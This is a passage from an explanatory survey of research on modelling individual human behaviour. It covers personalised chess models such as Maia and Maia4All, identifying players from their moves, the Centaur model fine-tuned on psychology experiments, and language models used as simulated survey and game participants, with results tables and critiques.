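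McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the models with the least data overfitted, learning accidents of the training games as if they were the player's habits. The training procedure makes this likely, because Maia has hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights and each individual model processed about 7.5 million training positions, counting repeats, however short the player's record. At 40 positions per game, 1,176 games contain about 47,000 positions, so training repeated each one about 160 times, compared with about 14 times for the longest records. If a player happened to retreat an attacked bishop in four similar positions, a network with this many weights could learn to predict with near certainty that the player always does so.

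Smaller training adjustments would probably have done less harm, but the network also learns less from them. In trials on players with at least 10,000 games, the individual models beat the nearest Maia by 4.3 points. When the researchers made each adjustment a hundred times smaller, the lead shrank to 0.3 points.

### How Maia4All works

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) got a similar gain from far fewer games by fitting fewer numbers to each person and starting from better values. Its four-step method, Maia4All, builds on Maia-2, which has an embedding of 128 numbers for each rating range.

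1. **Enrich the model.** The researchers chose 1,100 "prototype" players, the 100 most active at each of 11 rating levels, and used up to about 2,500 games from each. Every prototype got an embedding of their own, which started as a copy of the one for their rating range. Training then adjusted these embeddings and the rest of the network together, so that the network learned to respond to differences between individuals.
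2. **Match the new player.** A second network examines the positions before and after each of the new player's recorded moves, and estimates which prototypes play most like that person.
3. **Choose a starting point.** The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings.
4. **Adjust the embedding.** Training changes only those 128 numbers, to make the new player's recorded moves more probable. The rest of the network stays fixed.

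The researchers tested this on 110 new players, ten from each rating level. They used each player's earliest blitz games of 2023 for adaptation and the last 2,048 positions of the year for testing. Without adaptation, Maia-2 matched 51.46% of moves, with a perplexity of 4.53.

| Games from the new player | Maia-2, plain fine-tuning | Enriched model, starting from rating | Maia4All | Maia4All perplexity |
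|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.89% | 52.49% | 53.22% | 4.30 |
| 50 | 51.93% | 52.79% | 53.34% | 4.27 |
| 200 | 51.96% | 52.98% | 53.48% | 4.24 |
| 500 | 51.95% | 53.08% | 53.65% | 4.23 |

Plain fine-tuning here means adjusting a new embedding without the first three steps. It doesn't make predictions worse, because adjusting only 128 numbers limits overfitting, but it gains only about half a point even with 500 games. Maia4All gains 1.76 points from 20 games and 2.19 from 500, so the first 20 games provide about 80% of the improvement.

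### What the first 20 games contribute

Matching alone barely improved on Maia-2. Before the final adjustment, Maia4All's accuracy was 51.67% with 20 games and 51.80% with 500. The adjustment produced most of the gain, but the starting point also mattered, since the same adjustment from a rating-based start reached only 52.49% with 20 games.

The k/(2n) formula from the section on imperfect choice helps explain why. Twenty games provide about 800 moves, and fitting 128 free numbers to 800 moves would add about 0.08 nats to the log loss on average. Maia4All's improvement over Maia-2 with twenty games is 0.053 nats, so fitting the numbers from scratch could add more error than it removes. With a good starting point, the numbers need only small changes.

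The matching and the adjustment use the 20 games to select and blend patterns that the network learned from millions of games by other people. They cannot teach it a new way of responding to a position, so Maia4All could probably not learn a habit unlike anything in those millions of games. With more data from the player, changing the network itself becomes worthwhile. Adjusting all its weights was less accurate than adjusting only the embedding at 20 games (52.97% against 53.22%), but more accurate at 500 (53.95% against 53.65%).

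Some of the improvement may come from adapting to blitz rather than to individual players. The version of Maia-2 described earlier was trained on rapid games, but this test used blitz. If Tang and colleagues started from that version, enriching it with blitz games would have improved its predictions for blitz players in general. Training Maia-2 on the prototypes' games without giving them separate embeddings would help test this, but the paper reports no such control. The problem doesn't affect the 0.73-point advantage of a matched start over a rating-based one at 20 games, because both use the enriched model.

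The test players must also have been very active, because the researchers tested the same method with about 2,500 games per new player. The 20-game condition used only a small part of their records, and someone who has played only 20 games in total may have less settled habits.

Tang and colleagues say Maia4All is 250 times more data-efficient than the older method because it gets a similar gain from 20 games instead of 5,000. The ratio is about 120 if we use the median of 2,432 training games instead of 5,000. The older method's gains also grew to more than 5 points with the longest records, which suggests that 20 games capture well under half of what is predictable about an individual. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different players and networks.

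The researchers also tried the approach on writing. They enriched the language model Llama 3.1 8B with books by 100 prolific authors, then adapted it to 30 other authors using 2,000 tokens (word fragments) from each. This predicted the writing of 22 of the 30 better than direct adaptation did, and that of the other eight slightly worse. Average perplexity fell only from 16.8 to 16.5.

### Identifying players by their moves

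Behavioural stylometry means identifying people from their actions alone. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this by running all 400 individual models on a set of games and choosing the model that matched the most moves. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier adapted a method for recognising speakers by voice to place players with similar styles near each other in an abstract space. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each player a "style vector" of 256 numbers, which controls how strongly a shared network applies each of 32 sets of learned changes.

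| Method | Candidates | Games examined | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Maia models | 400 | 10 | 86% |
| Individual Maia models | 400 | 100 | 98% |
| The same, without the first ten half-moves | 400 | 10 | 47% |
| The same, without the first ten half-moves | 400 | 100 | 95% |
| Voice-recognition method | 400 | 100 | 99.5% |
| Maia4All's matching network | 1,100 | about 20 | 89% |
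| Style vectors, players used in training | 47,864 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Style vectors, other players | 10,000 | 100 | 87.6% |

Maia4All's 89% accuracy does not show that its matching network can recognise a new player, because the candidates were the prototypes whose games had trained the network. The result is still impressive, because the test also excluded the first ten half-moves and a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

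People's mistakes are as distinctive as their good moves. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only blunders from the 100 games, accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. Individual data can therefore help predict the errors that a strong program predicts least accurately.

A model can identify a player accurately even when adapting to that player hardly improves its predictions, because small differences add up over many moves. In an extreme case, Hanna (2026, *Amadeus*) trained a chess network on online games and then on elite tournament games, leaving out every game by eight leading grandmasters. He then fitted 128 numbers to each grandmaster's games against other opponents. On games held out from the fitting, each player's own numbers predicted their moves better than any of the other seven sets. Yet adaptation lowered log loss by only 0.007 nats per move, about an eighth of Maia4All's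 improvement from 20 games.

Using a player's own numbers instead of another player's gave an even smaller average advantage, 0.0044 nats per move. Over about 5,900 test moves per player, that adds up to 26 nats. If the moves were independent, the odds in favour of the right player over a typical wrong one would be more than a hundred billion to one. High identification accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts someone well.

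Much of what identifies a player is their choice of openings. When the individual Maia models had only ten games from which to identify a player, leaving out the first ten half-moves nearly halved their accuracy. Hanna found something similar when he simulated games between pairs of his grandmasters, whose real games against each other he had kept out of training. With a second method of adaptation, the share of simulated games that would need a different opening to match the real mix fell from 55% to 44%. Chance alone would account for 32 to 38%, because each pair had so few real games. The method did not make the pattern of wins, draws and losses more realistic.

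### Smaller gains for elite players

Adapting Maia-2 to the 16 famous players studied by Sogliuzzo and colleagues raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The largest gain was 1.4 points, for the former world champion Alexander Alekhine, and accuracy fell slightly for three players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also report smaller gains in early attempts to model grandmasters. They suggest that the best players often choose nearly optimal moves, which leaves less room for a model of human habits to help.

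The half-point gain is still consistent with the Maia4All results. Sogliuzzo and colleagues trained only new embeddings and kept the rest of Maia-2 fixed, without Maia4All's enrichment or matching. Plain fine-tuning like this gained about the same amount for ordinary players. The team also started from Maia-2's embedding for everyone rated above 2000, most of whom are far weaker than world champions. Testing the full Maia4All method on grandmasters would show how much of the difference is due to the players.

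The match in style, measured by comparing the kinds of changes moves make to the board, improved somewhat more. Fine-tuning reduced the average difference between model and player from 0.159 to 0.141. Two separate sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046, so most of the gap remained.

### Marginal and total human data

A model's marginal human data is the data needed to adapt it, once trained, to one more person. Its total human data includes everything people contributed to the model before that. The two amounts can differ by a factor of millions.

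| Method | Games behind the shared model | Games from each person | Numbers fitted to each person | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Maia models, longest records | 12 million | about 13,000 (median) | the whole network | 5.2 |
| Maia4All | 169 million, plus up to 2.75 million by prototypes | 20 | 128 | 1.8 |
| Style vectors | 244 million | about 3,500 (median) | 256 | 4.6 |

Omi and colleagues' style vectors raised accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, but these players had supplied the 244 million games in the first place. The researchers also applied the method to Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. They started with a shared model trained on more than 800,000 players. Adapting it to each of 2,000 players, using 100 five-minute games per player, raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%.

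Several results suggest that a small amount of data from one person is useful only because the shared model was trained on data from many other people. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues started from random weights instead of a trained Maia, accuracy was much lower, even for people who had played more than 40,000 games. The choice of Maia network hardly mattered. Tang and colleagues found that predictions got worse when all the prototypes came from one part of the rating scale. They also acknowledge that their method needs some people with long records, which new domains may not have.

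Identifying a player also depends on data from other players. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a stylometry model, apparently the voice-recognition method, that learned from 63.7 million games by 16,181 amateurs and did much worse when trained on only a few hundred players. Omi and colleagues report that the voice-recognition method identified 79.1% of players in a pool of 2,844 when trained on 400 players.

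Limiting the data a system may hold about any one person would therefore do little to stop it from adapting to individuals if it could still learn from everyone else. Limiting the total amount of human data might do much more, but these studies do not show how much. Tang and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, but not the millions of games used to train Maia-2. A human-blind engine could use 800 moves by one person to fit a few parameters of imperfect choice, such as the precision λ. But it could not use an embedding to place that person among others, because it would never have learned how people differ.

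## Language models fine-tuned on psychology experiments

Fine-tuning a language model on about ten million choices from psychology experiments lets it predict new participants' choices better than most of the specialised models psychologists have built. The best-known example is Centaur, which has a log loss of 0.44 on new participants, compared with 0.58 for the same language model before fine-tuning. A later study of smaller models suggests that about two thirds of such a gain comes from the first 600,000 choices.

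These language models had learned from a vast amount of human writing before fine-tuning, so the results show how much extra data such a system needs. A human-blind system would probably need much more.

### How Centaur works

Psychologists usually write a separate cognitive model for each kind of task, with a few parameters to fit. *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models* (Binz and Schulz, 2024) found that language models fine-tuned on experimental data could outperform these cognitive models. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale.

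The Psych-101 dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, many of which study learning, memory or decisions under risk. The researchers who collected it rewrote each person's whole session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. In one task, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The transcript of each trial gives a description of a tree, the key the person pressed to plant or reject it, and the points earned. An average session contains about 178 choices.

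Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The researchers left these parameters unchanged and added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable corrections to the model's layers. If X is a layer's input and W its original weights, the new output is

Y = XW + α · X · L₁ · L₂,

where α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ compresses the input to just eight numbers, and L₂ expands them to the size of the output. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together have 131,072. Across the whole model, the adapters add 0.15% to the number of parameters, or about 100 million.

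Training adjusts the adapters to predict the human choices and ignores errors on all other words, including the instructions, the tree descriptions and the points. The researchers made one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

### New participants and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101 in cover story, structure or subject. The table gives log losses.

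| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The test with a new cover story used a task in which people make two choices in a row to find a reward. Psych-101 includes a version with spaceships and planets, but the test used magic carpets instead. In the three-option test, people chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three.

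Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models partly reflects how the researchers fitted those models. Each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur and Llama could read each person's earlier choices and adapt. For the three-option task, the researchers used a cognitive model fitted to a two-option task, and it did little better than random guessing (1.10).

The logical reasoning result is also hard to interpret. The questions came from the LSAT, which normally offers five answers, and a random guess among five scores 1.61. Unless participants also gave other answers that were harder to predict, Centaur did better than Llama but no better than random guessing.

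Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur and Llama on nine studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it. Centaur's predictions were again closer to the human answers, although the Psych-101 tasks it was trained on are all much simpler.

### What the added choices contributed

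Fine-tuning reduced the log loss on new participants by 0.14 nats. That raises the typical probability the model gives to a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) scored models on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect prediction of every choice, and averaged the results over 34 tasks. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 32% before fine-tuning on Psych-101 and 48% afterwards. Cognitive models that researchers had fitted to data from these tasks scored 30%. Before fine-tuning, Llama had therefore already achieved two thirds of its final improvement over guessing and slightly outperformed the cognitive models.

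Llama achieved this using both its general training and the person's earlier choices in the same session, which were included in the prompt. Halfway through an average session, the prompt contained about 90 of these choices. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly 60,000 times as much as Psych-101 contains, and that text probably included many psychology papers about these same tasks.

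Some of the 0.14-nat improvement may have little to do with learning about people. In two of the tasks with two options, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had log losses of 0.76 and 0.73 before fine-tuning, both worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each option a 50% probability. It may have expected answers that the experiment did not allow, or been overconfident. Fine-tuning lowered the losses to 0.53 and 0.43, but part of each reduction only brought the model up to chance level.

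Oh and Gobet report that other kinds of fine-tuning do not produce the same gain. But general-purpose fine-tuning also does not teach a model the format of these transcripts, which could explain part of the difference. A stricter control would be to fine-tune Llama on the same transcripts with the human choices replaced by those of artificial agents.

### A learning curve for participants

Oh and Gobet also varied the amount of human data by fine-tuning Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B on between one sixteenth and all of the Psych-101 training data. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so only the number of participants changed. The log losses in the table are calculated from the gains they report for each doubling of the data, and the other figures are approximate.

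| Participants | Choices | Log loss | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.647 | 0% |
| 3,400 | 600,000 | 0.555 | 67% |
| 6,800 | 1.2 million | 0.539 | 78% |
| 13,500 | 2.4 million | 0.526 | 88% |
| 27,000 | 4.8 million | 0.517 | 94% |
| 54,000 | 9.7 million | 0.509 | 100% |

(These losses are not comparable with the earlier ones for Centaur, because Oh and Gobet average over tasks and Binz and colleagues average over choices.)

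About 21 participants per experiment were enough for two thirds of the gain. Nobody tested a smaller subset, so it is unknown how few would have been enough. A few participants per experiment might teach the model the format and the most common habits.

At the largest participant counts, each doubling of participants lowers the loss by about a fifth less than the previous doubling. If that continued, unlimited participants would lower the loss by only about another 0.03 nats. This estimate is rough, but it supports Oh and Gobet's conclusion that more participants of the same kind would add little.

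There is no such curve for the number of experiments. Oh and Gobet expect it to be more informative, and the results on matrix games suggest the same, since the number of games limited the fit there more than the number of choices did. A suitable test would train models on 10, 20, 40 and 80 experiments, with the total number of choices fixed, and measure how accurately they predict experiments outside all four sets.

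### Model size and transfer

Centaur's size contributes little to its accuracy on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when its adapters had the same rank as Centaur's, and one with 0.6 billion did so with a rank of 32. Their reproduction scored slightly worse than the published Centaur, so matching the published model may take slightly more parameters.

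Size matters much more for new experiments than for familiar ones. The researchers tested their models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a newer collection 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. The losses of eight comparable fine-tuned models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats on these experiments, a spread of 0.245 nats, compared with only 0.028 on familiar experiments.

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B scored 0.869 on the new experiments, better than 11 of the 14 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a small model on nearly ten million human choices therefore helped less in unfamiliar tasks than the larger model's size and general training. Fine-tuning can still help in new settings, since Centaur beat a Llama of its own size in several of them. But a model's accuracy on the experiments it was trained on is weak evidence of how well it will predict people elsewhere.

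Psych-101 also has two gaps that more participants of the same kind would not fill. Most of its participants come from rich Western countries. It does not track participants across experiments, so a model trained on it cannot learn, for example, whether people who gamble cautiously also explore less when learning a new task.

### Do the models use the task or cues in the transcripts?

Some critics argue that Centaur succeeds by exploiting patterns in the sequence of choices. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between two keys, and a model can predict this without knowing what the keys mean. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu removed crucial information about the task and found that Centaur still predicted people much better than cognitive models did.

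In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) made three kinds of changes to the transcripts of the four tasks where Centaur had the largest advantage over cognitive models.

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order always to answer J, it again beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the sequence of choices, it beat them on two.

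Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur's predictions were significantly worse under all three changes, so it was also using the information those changes removed.

The cognitive models were weak baselines on these tasks. According to the figures in Oh and Gobet's paper, the model for the garden task had a log loss of 0.91, much worse than a coin toss, and the other three were only moderately better than random guessing. The instruction to answer J is also a questionable test of a model that predicts people, because the transcript still showed a real participant pressing other keys. A good predictor should expect that person to keep ignoring the instruction.

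Oh and Gobet tested the criticism on more tasks. They used eight of their own models and 27 experiments, and measured how much of each model's improvement over random guessing remained as they removed information.

| Information left in the transcript | Improvement that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices, with vague descriptions of what people saw and earned | −12% |
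| Choices alone, with a minimal instruction | −26% |

The vague descriptions kept the layout of each trial but replaced details, for example by writing "some points" instead of the number. The predictions then became worse than random guesses. This is strong evidence that these models rely on what participants saw and earned, and can't predict well from the sequence of choices alone. The sequence could still contain useful information, because a model trained on complete transcripts may be confidently wrong when it reads an altered one.

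The researchers also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The predictions barely changed when the trials were independent but changed a good deal when each question depended on the previous answer, as they should.

These results come from smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur, so they are only indirect evidence against the critics' claims. Lehmen and colleagues tested Centaur itself and found that it depended less on earlier answers than Llama did and more on information about the task. Together, the studies suggest that Centaur uses patterns in the choices but does not depend on them in most tasks.

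Individual tasks may still have flaws. In one, people uncover tiles on a 7 × 7 board, and several of Oh and Gobet's models reached a log loss of 0.00 after fine-tuning. People's choices are not that predictable, so the transcripts or the scoring probably reveal the answers. The main averages exclude this task.

### Predicting one choice and simulating a session

A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice but poor at simulating a whole session, in which it has to continue from its own earlier choices. Suppose a person repeats the previous choice 90% of the time and switches when it stops earning rewards. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.9 to a repeat has a log loss of 0.33, less than half that of a coin toss. But when it simulates a session, it switches at random, regardless of the payoffs.

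Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way. In the horizon task, where people choose repeatedly between two options and must decide how much to explore, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much. In the two-step task, its simulated participants differed from each other in much the same way as real ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions what can be concluded from Centaur's predictive success, but accepts that Centaur reproduced the structure of people's imperfect behaviour in the two-step task.

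Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found less human-like behaviour in three tasks.

1. **Reversal learning.** One of two options paid off 80% of the time, and after 50 trials the odds switched. Centaur adapted only weakly, and some simulated participants never changed their choice. Llama adapted more normally, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. The comparison data came from a simulated learner, not from people.
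2. **The horizon task.** People explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own play did not show this effect.
3. **Card sorting.** People had to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changed. This task was not in Psych-101, and the specialised model was better at both prediction and simulation.

The two teams' results for the horizon task are hard to reconcile, but the teams measured different things. A model could earn about the same average reward as people without responding to the number of choices left.

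Centaur can also be too capable to pass for a person. Critics cited by O'Grady (2025) in *Science* pointed out that it recalls too many digits in memory tests and responds faster than people can. For predicting people, the simulation failures matter most when a system must look several steps ahead, because errors in early predictions affect all later ones.

### Other kinds of human data

Oh and Gobet compare Centaur with three families of models that learned from different records of human behaviour.

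| Model | Human data used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people |
| Be.FM | 82,057 observations of 68,779 people in economic games, personality data on 17,667 people, and 2,703 research papers |
| Socrates | 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments |
| HumanLLM | 1.2 million training examples based on Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon |

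Socrates was trained on far more participants than Centaur, but on only about seven responses from each. Its data also describe each person's background, which Centaur's dataset, Psych-101, leaves out. Socrates is therefore better suited to modelling how groups differ than how one person learns over hundreds of trials. HumanLLM is trained on what people write outside experiments and aims to predict individuals. Be.FM is trained on research papers as well as behavioural data, so it also learns from researchers' conclusions about behaviour.

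GeCCo, by Rmus and colleagues (2025), uses a language model without fine-tuning it. The method gives the language model some behavioural data and prompts it to write a cognitive model as a short computer program. Ordinary software fits the program's parameters, and the language model then tries to improve the program based on how well it performed. Oh and Gobet report that in four kinds of task, the resulting programs matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best models written by people.

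Binz and colleagues show how compact such a program can be, using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and used Centaur to find predictable choices that the formula got wrong. They changed the formula to a weighted average of the two strategies. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the first formula got 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the final formula 71.7.

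The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, but the formula also depended on what DeepSeek-R1 had learned from text and what Centaur had learned from Psych-101. Simulated choices can also contain information from earlier human data, as BEAST's artificial choices did. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system that developed theories of choice from 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, so those theories depend partly on the millions of human choices used to train Centaur.

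## Language models as stand-ins for survey and game participants

A general-purpose language model can play the part of a survey respondent or game player without fine-tuning. Given only facts such as a person's age, sex and politics, it predicts that person's answers about as well as assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. In a study of 1,052 Americans, adding interviews and survey answers raised accuracy on social and political questions from 60% to 73%, but didn't help in economic games. Data on the choices 108 students made in another game did improve predictions of how groups of people would play new games.

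As with the fine-tuned models, this human data comes on top of the text that the models had already learned from.

### How a simulation works

A researcher writes a prompt that describes a person and a question or game, samples the model's answer, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that give each answer is the model's predicted distribution. The researcher compares this distribution with the answers of real people.

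Manning and Horton (2025) used the 11–20 money request game in *General Social Agents*. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so the game is a convenient test of level-k reasoning.

The table compares the choices of 108 students in an earlier experiment with those of a hypothetical model.

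| | 11–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Hypothetical model | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 17.1 | 0.3 |

The hypothetical model gets the average right, but it assigns zero probability to the numbers that 38% of the students chose, so its log loss is infinite. Comparing only averages would not reveal this error.

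GPT-4o got both the average and the spread of the students' choices wrong. Without instructions about how to reason, it asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. The KL divergence, KL(students ‖ GPT-4o), was 2.7. If the logarithm is natural, guessing uniformly among the ten numbers would have given about 0.54, so GPT-4o predicted the students much less accurately than random guessing.

### Predicting the results of experiments

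Three lines of work in 2023 established the use of language models as stand-ins for human participants. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced simulated survey respondents called "silicon samples", according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). Horton proposed using language models as simulated economic agents. Aher and colleagues simulated participants in four kinds of experiment, including economic games and social psychology experiments. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, they found many human-like patterns, which larger models often reproduced more faithfully.

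Later studies tested whether simulations could predict treatment effects, or how much a change in an experiment alters people's average response. The largest of these, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants in each version of an experiment, and the predicted effect was the difference between its average answers for the different versions.

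The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

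Predicted effects can correlate highly with actual effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is three times the actual shift. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects.

Other studies scored the direction or presence of effects. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 economics experiments conducted in real-world settings, with more difficulty on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical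 dilemmas.

Predicting an average effect is easier in one respect than predicting how one person will respond, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. A model can therefore get the effect right without being able to tell participants apart.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, based on data about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of twins on unfamiliar questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Those questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and took each person about 145 minutes to answer.

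The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. 1,784 people took part, many in several studies. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins separate people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones.

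| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model given no information about the person achieved almost 90% of the full twin's improvement over random answers. Adding the person's other answers to the demographic version did not produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy, although it did raise the correlation.

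The two measures can differ like this because twins can rank people correctly and still miss their actual answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. The average error is one point either way, but only the twins' predictions show who gave the higher answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a related result for personality questionnaires, where a low average error often came from predictions close to a typical person's score.

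The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Each study had about 700 twins on average, but their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Averaging the answers of about eight randomly chosen people would typically give an error of that size.

Peng and colleagues tried newer models, fine-tuning and other settings, but the best correlation was only 0.23. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Centaur made the twins worse.

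### What interviews and survey answers add

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger benefit from personal data. An automated voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 people about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

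The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. The researchers removed from the prompt the answers being predicted, along with survey questions that closely duplicated interview questions. The games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Information or method | Survey accuracy | Personality correlation | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
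| Same answer for everyone (most common or average) | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Person's own short description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

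The fine-tuned model, a version of Qwen, also learned from other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict.

An earlier version of this study became known for reporting 85% accuracy. That figure was the interview simulation's accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. By the same calculation, the interview simulation in the table would score 87%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%.

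The noise ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach given people's inconsistency, is also higher than people's agreement with themselves. Someone who gives one of two answers 90% of the time will repeat their earlier answer only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 90% of the time. If every survey question had two options and everyone wavered equally, agreement of 79.5% would imply a ceiling of about 88%. The simulations may therefore have more room to improve than the last row of the table suggests.

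When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy was still 67.1%. The shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographics. Summaries that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking reached 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people said about themselves.

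None of this information improved predictions in the games. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money, and no prompted simulation had a lower error than the demographic version's 0.27. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, mostly by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. People may describe their values accurately in an interview without revealing how they will act when money is at stake.

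Park and colleagues' survey questions covered some of the same subjects as their interviews. Interviewees had already stated the answer to about one question in ten and given grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' questions were less closely related to what participants had already told them, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. The studies also used different language models and measures. Park and two of his co-authors later co-founded a company that sells simulations of people. A direct comparison would test Park and colleagues' simulations on Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes.

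### Calibrating simulated players on one game

Manning and Horton used human data to learn about a group rather than individuals. They wrote ten prompts describing different ways to play the 11–20 game, such as reasoning one to three steps ahead or picking low numbers at random. GPT-4o played the game 100 times with each prompt, and the researchers then found the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the choices of 108 students. Two prompts made up most of the mixture, one for thinking one to three steps ahead (47%) and one for thinking zero to five steps ahead (34%).

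They tested this mixture on two variants of the game without refitting it. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 pays the same basic amount. In the "cycle" variant, a player can also win the bonus by asking for 20 when the other player asks for 11. The table shows KL divergences from the human choices. The uniform-guessing column is calculated from the published percentages and assumes natural logarithms.

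| Game | Uniform guess | GPT-4o, no instructions | Calibrated mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (used for calibration) | 0.54 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
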